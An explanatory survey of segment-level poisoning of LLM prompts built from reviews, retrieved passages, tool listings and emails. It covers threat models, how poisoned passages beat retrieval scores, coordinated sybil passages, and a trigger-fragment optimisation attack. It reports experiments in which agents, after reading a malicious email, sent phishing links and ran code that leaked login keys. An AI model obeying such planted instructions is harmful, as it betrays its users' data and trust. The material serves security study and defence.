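# Segment-level data poisoning of LLM prompts built from retrieved passages, reviews and documents: the threat model

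## Prompts built from many sources, and what it means to poison one segment

Segment-level data poisoning is an attack on software that builds a language model's prompt by joining text from several outside sources. The attacker controls one or a few of those sources and writes text there to change the model's answer, but does not alter the text from the other sources or the model itself. Shopping sites, search engines and office assistants all build prompts this way, so an attacker may be able to get text into someone else's prompt by posting a customer review or a web page, without breaking into anything.

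Consider an online shop that prints a short summary of its customers' opinions beside each product. Amazon launched a feature of this kind in 2023, at first for some mobile shoppers in the United States, and Amazon's guide for shoppers places the summary under the words "Customers say". Suppose a kettle has 100 reviews. Ninety-nine come from people who bought it and wrote what they thought. The other comes from somebody who wants it to sell badly, say a rival manufacturer. To make the summary, the shop's software takes a fixed instruction, pastes the reviews after it and sends the whole text to a language model. The prompt looks roughly like this:

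> Please summarise the following reviews.
> Review 1: Boils fast, a bit loud.
> Review 2: The lid stuck after a month.
> …
> Review 57: (the rival's text)
> …
> Review 100: Good value.

This is a *multi-source prompt*, which consists of an instruction and several *segments*, each from one source. Review 57 is the *poisoned segment* and the other 99 are *clean segments*. The rival can write two kinds of poison. The first is *corrupted evidence*, a lie about the kettle, such as a claim that the handle melts, which the model is left to summarise along with everything else. The second is an *adversarial instruction*, which orders the model to do something other than summarise. In that case, the summary is the *target task*, and whatever the rival wants in its place is the *injected task*.

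Amazon summarizes only reviews of verified purchases, and uses machine-learning models and human investigators to catch fakes. These measures make a hostile review more expensive, but a rival can still become a verified purchaser by buying one kettle.

### Notation, and four applications

Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, an attack that works with a single poisoned segment, describe such prompts with a notation that carries over to most of the field. Write *s* for the instruction and *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for the segments, one from each of *n* sources. The software joins the segments in some order to make the data *x*:

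*x* = *x*_π(1) ∥ *x*_π(2) ∥ … ∥ *x*_π(n)

Here ∥ means "followed by" and π is a permutation, or ordering, of the numbers 1 to *n*. The model's response is *r* = *f*(*s*, *x*). An attacker who controls source *j* chooses only the text of *x*ⱼ. The attack succeeds if *r* matches the attacker's intended response in words or in meaning. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the fraction of trials that succeed.

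The order has its own symbol because the attacker usually doesn't know it. A shop might sort reviews by date, but retrieved passages and lists of tools often have no natural order. Wang and colleagues point out that a provider can also shuffle the segments on purpose, so the rival can't be sure whether his review will come first, last or in the middle.

The same formula covers four common applications.

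| Application | Instruction *s* | One segment | Who writes the segment | Response *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review summary | Summarise the reviews | A review | A customer | A paragraph for shoppers |
| News overview | Summarise the event | An article about the event | A news outlet | An overview for readers |
| Question answering with retrieval | Answer from these passages | A retrieved passage | Whoever wrote or edited the source document | An answer |
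| Tool selection by an agent | Pick a tool for this task | A tool's name and description | The tool's developer | The tool that the agent will use |

An agent, in the last row, is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software. Its data includes the user's description of the task as well as the tool descriptions. The attacker's goal differs slightly from row to row. In a review summary, the hostile segment has to shift the overall verdict. With tool descriptions, the attacker wants the agent to choose one over the others, and the agent then acts on that choice.

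The numbers differ as well. Wang and colleagues tested products with 100 reviews, news events with 6 articles and questions with 10 passages, so that one poisoned segment made up 1%, about 17% and 10% of the segments. (They capped the reviews at 100 because the open models that they could run accept only so much text.)

### How retrieval fills the prompt

A shop can paste all the reviews of one kettle into a prompt, but Wikipedia or a large company's full set of documents is too big for that, so question-answering systems select a few passages first. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), and researchers at Facebook introduced it in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG security, describes the standard pipeline. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave she can take.

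Long before she asks, software splits every document in the company's collection into passages. Their size is a compromise, because a very long passage mixes several subjects and a very short one loses the context that gave it its meaning. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an *embedding vector*, a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that lie close together. The software stores all these vectors.

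When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the software compares that vector with the stored ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the *similarity score* of a question *Q* and a passage *T*ᵢ as

*S*(*Q*, *T*ᵢ) = Sim(*E*_Q(*Q*), *E*_T(*T*ᵢ))

with *E*_Q and *E*_T (the letters are changed here to keep *f* for the model) as the encoders for questions and passages, which may be one and the same. A common choice for Sim is cosine similarity: multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they stand at right angles. With toy vectors of two numbers, a question at (1, 0) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.8, while a passage at (0, 1) scores 0. Real vectors are far longer but the arithmetic is the same.

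*Top-k retrieval* keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. Many systems first score a larger batch, then use a slower, more precise model called a re-ranker to choose the final *k*. The software joins these passages with the question and an instruction to form the prompt, and the language model generates an answer from it. In the notation above, *n* equals *k*, and the segments are the selected passages.

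None of these steps checks whether a passage is true or who wrote it. The score measures closeness in meaning to the question, and a false passage about parental leave can be just as close as the correct one. Mu and colleagues attribute the weakness to both the retriever, which matches by meaning, and the generator, which relies too heavily on whatever context it receives. Unlike the kettle's rival, an attacker on a RAG system must get his passage among the *k* retrieved before it can influence anything.

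### One stream of tokens

Once the software has joined the segments, the boundaries between them have much less effect on how the model processes the prompt than on how a person reads it. Software cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The same is true in chat products, which organize a conversation into separate messages from a system, a user and an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", and the markers that show where one speaker stops and another starts are tokens in that sequence too.

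Tokens don't identify who wrote them. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) note in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has one embedding per token, so the word "delete" enters the model as the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model has to work out from context whether to follow a piece of text as an instruction or process it as data.

Older computing systems had this problem and mostly solved it. Telephone networks once sent control signals down the same line as voices, so people could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. In an SQL injection attack on a database (SQL is the usual language for database commands), text typed into a web form runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in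 advance which part is the command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete remedy. Inside a model, he argues, "there is only ever ‘next token’", so every defence has to impose the distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have it.

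The failure can occur without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email assistant that was ordered never to act on requests found in emails. When it was given a friendly message about a team outing to summarise, the assistant sent a confirmation by email because the message requested one.

They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Take an instruction *s*, some data *x* and a short unrelated request *q*, called a probe. Put the probe once in the data and once in the instruction, and compare:

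sep(*f*) = E[ D( *f*(*s*, *q* ∥ *x*), *f*(*s* ∥ *q*, *x*) ) ]

D measures the difference between the model's two distributions of likely responses, and E averages it over many examples. A model that simply concatenated its two inputs would receive the same string both times and score exactly 0. For practical tests, the team built 9,160 examples in which one word in the response shows whether the model answered the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the response contains "murder", the model answered the probe. With the probe in the data, Gemma-7B returned only the sentiment, while Phi-3 returned the sentiment and then the answer about crows.

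None of the models in that 2024 test separated instructions from data well, and rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made it less useful. Those models are old now, but later work suggests the problem persists. The *ASIDE* design rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle, so that "delete" in a review and "delete" in an instruction become different vectors. Averaged over the models tested, this cut the ASR from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injected instructions and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

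Commercial developers also train models to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI described its version in March 2026 as a "Chain of Command", in which each instruction has an authority level. Such a ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies the source of each piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internals of several models and found that the models often identify a text's source more by its style than by its official label.

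This explanation has two limits that matter for multi-source prompts. First, a label that marks the reviews as data marks all 100 of them alike, so it doesn't help the model distinguish review 57 from review 58. Second, inseparability accounts only for adversarial instructions. Even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly, it would still include the lie about the melting handle in the summary, because reviews are data it is supposed to use. Similarly, a parameterised query stops a stranger's text from running as a command but doesn't stop the database from storing a false entry.

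### Neighbouring attacks and early history

"Data poisoning" also has an older meaning in machine learning. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the injection of malicious training samples by an attacker with access to the training set, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) similarly places it in a small portion of the training pipeline. Poisoning of this kind changes the model and may, for example, plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that stays dormant until a certain trigger appears in the input. The backdoor is then present in every application that uses the model. A poisoned segment doesn't change the model's parameters and affects only the prompts that contain it, so if the shop deletes review 57, the next summary is free of it.

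Papers don't always reflect this difference in their terminology. Mu and colleagues use "data poisoning" for malicious text in a RAG collection, though they stress that the attacker needs no access to the model's weights. Zou and colleagues treat the difference mostly as one of feasibility, since corrupting the training of a model from Meta or Google is harder than editing a Wikipedia page.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types hostile text into his own session, typically to get around the developer's rules. With a poisoned segment, the user is more likely to be the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software scores CVs and a candidate who hides an instruction to the model in his CV. The recruiter uses the software normally but gets a corrupted score.

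The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the user was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and named *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository, and an application later feeds them to a model on behalf of someone else. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on its own test applications, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. Its evidence was a series of qualitative demonstrations, and the possible harms it identified included false summaries and biased search answers as well as stolen data.

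*PoisonedRAG* started a separate line of research on corrupted evidence in 2024. It planted a few false passages in collections of millions and steered the answers to chosen questions. Zou and colleagues distinguished their attack from prompt injection because the retriever may never select an injected instruction, and because detectors can catch instructions more easily than ordinary-looking statements. Work on poisoned collections has grown quickly since, and was the largest single topic in the RAG security literature that Mu and colleagues mapped, at 28.4%.

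Much of that work made the attacker's job easier by poisoning a large share of the passages. Wang and colleagues observe that *PoisonedRAG* and a related attack reported their strong results when poisoned passages made up most of the retrieved set, and that success dropped sharply when they were a minority. The rival in the kettle example has only one review in a hundred, a much weaker position.

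## What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The kettle's rival and the attacker in *PoisonedRAG* both control "a small part" of the data in some sense, but we can learn little about one from a result obtained with the other. Security researchers therefore accompany each attack with a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can do, what he knows and what he wants.

The attacker faces much the same restrictions in every threat model. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack on retrieval systems, the attacker can add documents to a collection but can't delete or change existing ones, or tamper with the retriever, the model or the user's question. The paper assumes this write access and leaves open whether any particular deployment would grant it. Threat models differ much more in how many texts the attacker may add and in what that number is measured against.

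### Three meanings of a small share

The *corpus share* is the attacker's part of the whole collection, the *segment share* is his part of the segments in one prompt, and the *token share* is his part of the words in that prompt. If he adds *m* texts to a collection of *N*, and *a* of the *n* segments in a prompt are his, then

corpus share = *m* / (*N* + *m*)

segment share = *a* / *n*

token share = tokens in his *a* segments / tokens in all *n* segments

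Suppose a company's assistant searches 2 million passages, and an attacker adds 5 false ones about parental leave. The attacker's corpus share is 5 in 2,000,005, or about 0.00025%. When an employee asks about parental leave, the system retrieves the top 5 passages. If the attacker's 5 passages score higher than every clean passage on the subject, the attacker's segment share is 100% and the model receives no clean passages. For a question about travel expenses, the attacker's segment share is probably zero.

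This is close to the default setup of Zou and colleagues, who added 5 texts per question and retrieved 5 passages. Their three collections held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, so the corpus share was two thirds lower in the largest collection than in the smallest, but the maximum segment share was 100% in all three. In general, if *B* texts target one question and the system retrieves *k* passages, the segment share is at most min(*B*, *k*) / *k*. Five texts can make up all of 5 retrieved passages, half of 10, or a tenth of 50.

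For this reason, *Divide and Doubt* (2026) keeps *B* and *k* as separate settings. It applies the budget *B* per question, as is common, so a "single-document" attack on 100 questions adds 100 documents to the collection.

In other papers, a small share means something else. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence, uses corpus shares of 5% to 30%. In the company's collection, 5% would be about 100,000 texts, or 20,000 times as many as in the example. But if those texts were spread evenly over all subjects, a prompt with 10 passages would contain at least one of them only about 40% of the time. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) typically allows the attacker 1 to 5 documents when 10 passages are retrieved, so at most half of the segments. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses 6 poisoned passages, a number chosen to dominate the top 10.

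The kettle summary has no retrieval step, so the rival's one review in 100 remains 1% of the segments. Its share of the tokens can be much larger. In the review data of Wang and colleagues, the average review had a length of 40 and the longest 1,357. If the rival's review is as long as the longest and the other 99 are average, it makes up about a quarter of the text. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) rules this out by limiting the attacker to one document of at most 100 words, which is within the length of an ordinary passage.

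Token share is also the better measure when many people write one segment. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many web searches and then write a report. The attacker adds a comment to an existing page written by other users, such as a Reddit thread. When the agent read whole threads, the attacker's words made up 0.5% to 4% of the retrieved text. When the agent saw only the search engine's extract, 13 words added to the extract's roughly 25 made up about a third of the segment.

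An attacker with a low segment share may still face little honest evidence. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrieved five passages from a clean collection for each of 50 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge which were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. They used this to argue that *PoisonedRAG*, which injects five texts per question, is unrealistic, and that an attacker should have to manage with one, as in their own attack, CorruptRAG. The same result suggests that one text is stronger than its share of the prompt implies, because perhaps only two of the four clean passages beside it say anything about the answer.

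### What the attacker knows

Researchers call most of these attackers black-box, but the label covers quite different levels of knowledge and access. In *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows nothing about the target system's internals and can't query it. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), he can query the model through its public interface. In *Cordon-MAS*, he knows the retriever type, the preprocessing steps and the model family. It is safer to consider each unknown separately than to rely on the label.

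For an attack on a retrieval system, the user's question is the most important thing to know, because the retriever compares each passage with the question's actual wording. Zou and colleagues give their attacker the exact question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve earlier attack variants and finds that six need the exact question and five need at least its topic. Hu and colleagues report that even a slight rewording of the question can halve an attack's effectiveness.

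There are several ways to manage with less. In *Phantom*, by Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), the attacker bets on one trigger, such as the name of a company or an athlete, and builds a document that the retriever should select only when a query contains it. The rest of the query can be anything. The *MIRAGE* attacker doesn't even have a topic list, so he generates a range of questions that people might plausibly ask about a document's subject. The attacker on deep-research agents sees neither the user's question nor the searches that the agent makes from it, but he can run related searches himself and note which public pages keep coming up. (In the experiments, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov picked the pages from the agents' own search results, which an outsider wouldn't normally see, so their test attacker knew somewhat more than the one in their threat model.)

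CorruptRAG and DenialRAG also use the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can get it by asking the system beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that he can't query the model, but he can usually look the answer up instead.

The developer's instruction is usually secret. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the kind of task but not the wording, and uses a language model to write a plausible substitute. For a task like summarising reviews, the substitute is unlikely to differ much from the real instruction. Secrecy should matter less when the attacker corrupts evidence than when they inject an instruction, because the developer's instruction already directs the model to use the evidence, whereas an injected instruction has to displace the developer's.

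With white-box access to the retriever, an attacker can calculate how each change of wording affects his passage's similarity to the question. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions about a user's own files, comes with a default retriever that anyone can download. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, assume intermediate access, in which the attacker can send text to the embedding model and get vectors back but can't see its parameters.

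Even an attacker who knows the retriever well doesn't know what score his passage has to beat or how the system splits documents. To enter the top *k*, a passage must outscore all but *k* − 1 of the clean passages, and an attacker who can't read the collection can't compute their scores. Hu and colleagues show that a boundary in an unexpected place can split the poisoned text in two, making it both less likely to be retrieved and less effective.

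Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can read the parameters of the model that writes the answer if they are public. If they aren't, the attacker tunes the segment on several open models and relies on the effect carrying over to the closed one. Chaudhari and colleagues first give the attacker full access to both the retriever and the model, then relax this assumption in the same way.

The rival can read the kettle's existing reviews, but *ObliInjection* doesn't require him to know the other segments, their number or their order. He has a language model write imitation reviews, guesses how many segments there will be and tests his own among the imitations in random orders. He can't test every order, since even ten passages can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. According to Wang and colleagues, the uncertainty hurts older prompt injections most, because they are designed for injected text that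 comes last and become much less effective when clean segments follow it.

The attacker may also not know which defence is running, as in *DenialRAG*. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, defences should be tested against adaptive attackers, even if most real attackers know less.

### What the attacker wants

Most research on poisoned collections concerns a *chosen false answer*. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, and succeeds if the system gives that answer. Zou and colleagues use the question of who runs OpenAI, with Tim Cook as the target answer. An attacker with this goal would naturally corrupt the evidence given to a question-answering system, where one short fact decides the outcome.

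The attacker may want a *slanted opinion or ranking*, such as a hostile summary or a report that recommends his product. These outputs have no single correct answer for him to replace. Review summaries, news overviews and product recommendations are all exposed to this kind of attack. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) describes an attacker who promotes the same entity with the same claim across many questions that he hasn't seen. Corrupted evidence can slant the output, but if only one of 100 reviews contains a lie about the handle, an honest summary might just report that one customer complained, so the rival has a reason to try an adversarial instruction instead. A tool's developer has the same choice, since he can exaggerate what his tool does or order the agent to pick it.

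An *injected task or tool call* needs an adversarial instruction almost by definition. In Wang and colleagues' review tests, the injected task is to replace the whole summary with a one-line verdict that the product is useless. Chang and colleagues consider attackers who want an agent to run a command that sends them the user's secret login keys. The possible harm depends on the application's tools. A review summariser that can only write text can mislead shoppers, but it can't send anyone a file as an email assistant can.

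A *refusal to answer* can come from either kind of poison. In Chaudhari and colleagues' attack, the attacker stops a model from answering any query that mentions a certain brand, and in Wang and colleagues' question-answering tests, the injected response is that the answer is unknown. Corrupted evidence may also lead to a refusal indirectly, if the passages contradict each other and the model doesn't pick an answer. Lee and Kim therefore sort responses into four groups: the correct answer, the attacker's answer, no answer, and some other wrong answer. The ASR counts only the attacker's answer, although any of the last three should satisfy an attacker who only wants to suppress the truth. Hu and colleagues include roughly this goal, in which the attacker names an answer for the system to avoid and accepts any false answer instead.

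*CODE* (2026) describes an attacker who plants documents to make a model reason for longer, and so at greater cost, while its answer stays correct. An operator who checks only the answers would not notice the attack.

The two kinds of poison are not perfectly distinct. The texts in CorruptRAG and DenialRAG assert a false answer and also present the correct one as outdated or mistaken. They are still corrupted evidence because they give no orders, but they do suggest to the model how to treat the other segments. Sorting the attacks by harm would group them differently. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) divides them into attacks on accuracy, fairness and privacy, and either a false claim or an order can cause at least the first of these harms.

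Attackers outside the laboratory seem to have cruder aims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined instructions planted on live web pages. Of the 8,894 instances meant to disrupt or degrade a system, 8,469 were what the study calls garbage injection, while targeted manipulation and data theft were rare. Some of the instructions were meant to protect a site's data or identify AI bots, rather than to attack. The study counted only instructions, not web pages with corrupted evidence, which would be far harder to count because a planted lie looks like any other sentence.

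### Six threat models compared

| Attack | Budget | Access | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | 5 texts per question by default | None to the collection or the model; the retriever's parameters in the white-box version only | The exact question | A chosen false answer, by corrupted evidence |
| CorruptRAG (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 text per question | None to the collection or to any parameters | The exact question and the correct answer | A chosen false answer, by corrupted evidence |
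| Phantom (Chaudhari and colleagues) | 1 document | Parameters of retriever and model at first; later, stand-in models only | A word or name that queries will contain | Refusal, biased opinion, abuse of the user, leaked passages or a tool call, by adversarial instruction |
| ObliInjection (Wang and colleagues) | 1 segment among 6, 10 or 100 | The model's parameters if public; otherwise stand-in models | The kind of task and public facts about its subject; not the instruction, the number of segments or their order | A chosen response, by adversarial instruction |
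| Chang et al. (Chang and colleagues) | 1 item | Queries to the embedding model only | The target query; not the collection | Any injected task, including tool calls |
| DenialRAG (Zhurekbay and colleagues) | 1 document of at most 100 words | None | The exact question and the correct answer; not the defence | A chosen false answer, by corrupted evidence |

The last five attackers each control only one text or segment, but their access differs. DenialRAG's attacker can only submit his document, while the attacker in the first version of Phantom can inspect every model in the system. ObliInjection's segment is also in the prompt from the start, whereas the texts in the retrieval attacks must first be retrieved.

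### What the defender controls and can't know

The defender is whoever runs the application. In the description by Zhurekbay and colleagues, the defender controls the retriever, the model and the system prompt. The defender can rewrite the user's question, filter or rewrite the retrieved passages, change the instructions to the model and check the answer before anyone sees it. The defender also sets much of what the attacker has to guess, including the number of segments and their order.

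The defender doesn't control everything that people write into the sources, and so can't guarantee that the collection is clean. The defender also doesn't know which retrieved passage is poisoned, or whether any is, and usually doesn't know the correct answer, since a system that already had it wouldn't need to look it up. Defences sometimes have to assume favourable conditions. *RAGuard*, for example, assumes that the collection contains a document with the correct answer.

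Counting opinions can't fully replace this missing knowledge. Suppose 99 reviewers are happy with the kettle and one writes that the handle melted. He may be the rival, or he may be the first customer to hit a real defect, in which case his review is the one shoppers most need to read. Retrieval has the same problem whenever a fact changes. On the day the company extends its parental leave, one new passage is right and all the older ones are wrong. CorruptRAG exploits this by presenting its false answer as the latest information.

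A shop defending against poisoned reviews has an advantage over most defenders because it has evidence from outside the text, such as who bought the product and when. The operator of a search tool that reads the open web often has little more than the page and its web address.

### One attacker posing as many sources

So far each poisoned segment has represented one dishonest source among many honest ones. But the defender can count segments without knowing how many people wrote them. *Coordinated sources* are sources that look independent even though one party, or several acting together, wrote their text. Security researchers call the false identities behind such sources *sybils*.

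How hard it is to gain a majority depends on the application. To outnumber 99 honest reviewers of a kettle, a rival must post 100 reviews. If the shop accepts reviews only from verified buyers, the rival must buy about 100 kettles under 100 names. In a system that retrieves 10 passages, 6 malicious texts are enough if all 6 are retrieved, however large the collection is.

*GuardRAG* (2026) describes an attacker whose passages back one another up on the same wrong answer. Lee and Kim formally define such a group as *S* passages that all support the attacker's answer *t* to a question *q* and meet two conditions. First, no two passages may overlap too much in wording. The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. "The handle melted" and "the handle cracked" share two words out of four, which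 gives 0.5, and identical texts give 1. The limit was 0.8, but the finished groups averaged 0.32. Second, another language model checks the group and rejects it if too many of its passages (3 of the 6 in the benchmark) support only the correct answer.

The variety gets such groups past filters that look for duplicates, and it also makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer. Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, prompts with 6 poisoned passages, 2 that supported the correct answer and 2 fillers. When the poisoned passages were near copies of each other, the model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of the questions. When the wording varied, so that the passages looked independent, it did so for 22.8%. Correct answers were rare in both cases, at 16.4% with near copies and 19.2% with varied wording, so repetition was enough to suppress them. With near copies, the model mostly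 declined to answer or gave some third answer.

Honest sources can depend on each other too. If five of the six articles about a news event rewrite the same agency report, an attacker who deceives the agency gets his claim into five segments without controlling any of the outlets. A defender who compares those five articles will find that they agree.

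## How a malicious segment reaches the prompt

For a malicious text to affect a model's answer, the attacker must first get it into a source that the application reads. The application must then include it in the prompt.

### Who can write to which source

Few outsiders can edit a company's handbook, but many other sources exist so that the public can write to them.

| Source | What an outsider needs | What stands in the way |
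|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | An account, and on some sites a purchase | Proof of purchase, fraud detection, human investigators |
| Forum comments | An account | Moderators, spam filters, votes by other users |
| Wikis | At most an account | Other editors, who can undo the change |
| Web pages | A website | Nobody checks the text, but a search engine has to find and rank it |
| Incoming email | The recipient's address | A spam filter |
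| Tool listings | A developer account, or a place to host the tool | Whatever review the directory carries out, if any |

Email is probably the easiest of these, since anyone who knows an address can send text to a mailbox that an assistant searches. Chang and colleagues point to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let a malicious email extract sensitive data without any action by the user. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that spam or a malicious download is enough to plant a document among the files an assistant searches on someone's computer. The attacker doesn't need to control the computer or know anything about the other files.

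Moderation works best against text that looks wrong to a person. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, showed 150 passages from three attacks to three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia, and asked whether each passage would survive a first review. They thought that 78% of Qian's own fluent passages would, against 34% of those from PoisonedRAG and 12% from an older attack whose output is close to gibberish. The volunteers saw only the text, though. A real Wikipedia patroller can also check which account made the edit and what else it has done, and other editors may remove the passage later. (Later removal protects an application only once it has refreshed its own copy of the page.)

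In some applications, the attacker only has to publish the malicious text. The rival's kettle review enters the prompt as soon as the shop accepts it, and an agent with a short list of tools likewise reads every description on the list. A system that picks 5 passages out of 2 million is much harder to reach, and much early research on injected instructions didn't test whether the malicious text would be retrieved. Chang and colleagues describe tests in which the user asks about the "latest email" and the latest email is the malicious one, and others in which the collection contains only the malicious text. Such tests measure what a model does with an instruction once it's in the prompt, but not how often the instruction would get there.

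### The score a passage has to exceed

Take a question *Q* and rank all the clean passages by their similarity to it, so that *c*₁ is the highest score, *c*₂ the second highest, and so on. Ignoring ties, a single poisoned passage *T* enters the top *k* exactly when

*S*(*Q*, *T*) > *c*ₖ

Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, the assistant retrieves 5 passages, and the six best clean passages have these (invented) scores:

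0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66

Suppose an assistant answers a question about parental leave using the 4 highest-scoring passages. One attacker plants a note that tells the assistant to forward the user's files. The note scores 0.15 because it has nothing to do with parental leave, and it would need more than 0.71 to be retrieved. Another attacker plants a passage that gives the wrong number of weeks. It scores 0.76, so it ranks fourth and displaces a clean passage that scored 0.71. If the assistant retrieved only 3 passages, the false one would need more than 0.77 and would be left out.

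An attacker needs higher scores to get several passages into the prompt. For all *a* of the attacker's passages to get in, the lowest-scoring one must outscore the passage ranked *k* − *a* + 1 among the clean passages. In this example, two passages must each score above 0.74. To fill the prompt, all five must score above 0.82, the score of the best clean passage.

The two planted texts in the example differ in how easily they get retrieved, as real ones do. Chang and colleagues took 11 standard test collections with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, picked 100 questions for each, and planted one document per question containing an instruction to give a fixed answer. With nothing added to help retrieval, the planted document never reached the top 5 in any collection. In a separate test, they planted a single false passage of the kind PoisonedRAG uses, also with nothing added, and it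 reached the top 5 for 46% of the questions in one collection, 56% in another and 100% in a third. An adversarial instruction therefore nearly always needs something extra to get retrieved, whereas corrupted evidence often doesn't, because a false passage about parental leave is already relevant to questions about parental leave.

### A part for the retriever and a part for the model

Chang and colleagues' solution is to write the document in two parts. A short *trigger fragment* *x* comes first and serves only to raise the similarity score. The *attack fragment* *D* follows it and carries the instruction. The attacker chooses *x* to make

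*f*(*x*) = Sim( *E*(*Q*), *E*(*x* ∥ *D*) )

as large as possible, where *E* is the embedding model. He can query this model, as any paying customer of OpenAI's service can, but not see its parameters. Since he can't read the collection either, he never learns *c*ₖ and can only push the score as high as he can within a length limit, by default ten tokens.

An attacker can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Chang and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, a statistical search technique from the 1990s, which draws random candidates, scores them and shifts later draws towards those that scored well. They prove that if every token adds its own fixed amount to the score, the number of queries needed grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size. Real embedding models meet that condition only roughly, but many average over a text's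 tokens, so word order has little effect on the result. The fragments tend to look like a jumble of keywords about the question's subject.

On average over the 11 collections, the document reached the top 5 for 28.4% of questions with three tokens, 63.0% with five and 94.1% with ten. The abstract's "near-100%" is fair for eight of the collections, but with ten tokens Chang and colleagues report 87.6% for a collection of COVID research, 77.5% for one of debating arguments and 74.0% for MS MARCO, a large set of web passages.

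The strength of the clean passages helps explain these differences, but the size of the collection doesn't. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, gave 99.8%, while the debating collection has fewer than 90,000. The *competition level*, as Chang and colleagues call *c*ₖ, averaged about 0.64 in a medical collection where the attack never failed. In MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and up to 0.82 for those where it failed. A company with several passages that answer a question well is therefore harder to attack on that question than one with a single vague passage.

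A better embedding model didn't prevent the attack. On a collection of financial questions, the attack's success rate was 100% against seven of eight models and 90% against OpenAI's. Preparing one document cost $0.21 on OpenAI's or Voyage's service, for at most 150,000 requests, and the attacker has to repeat the search for each question. The attack also works much better if the attacker knows which embedding model the target uses. Fragments tuned on any of the other seven models reached the top 5 on OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time, though those tuned on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight.

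#### What happened after retrieval

Chang and colleagues then tested whole systems. In plain question answering with open models, they used a single document designed to make the model answer "Yes" to every question. Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on the model and the collection, with many around 0.7.

The agent experiments used the Enron emails, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's mail. The user asked one of ten questions about office procedures, such as how the firm confirmed deals with brokers, and there was one malicious email for each question. The table gives the success rates for the strongest version of the attack, which puts the trigger fragment and the user's question before the instruction.

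| What the email tried to make the agent do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the malicious instructions into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that sends out login keys (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that sends out login keys (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

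The email reached the top 5 in at least 98% of trials in every row, so the differences between rows come from what the agents did with it. The best-known result, an 80% rate of stolen login keys, comes from one model in a multi-agent system where one agent read the email and another executed the code. A single GPT-4o agent almost never ran the code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent treated the code as a harmless request from the first because it saw neither the email nor the user's question.

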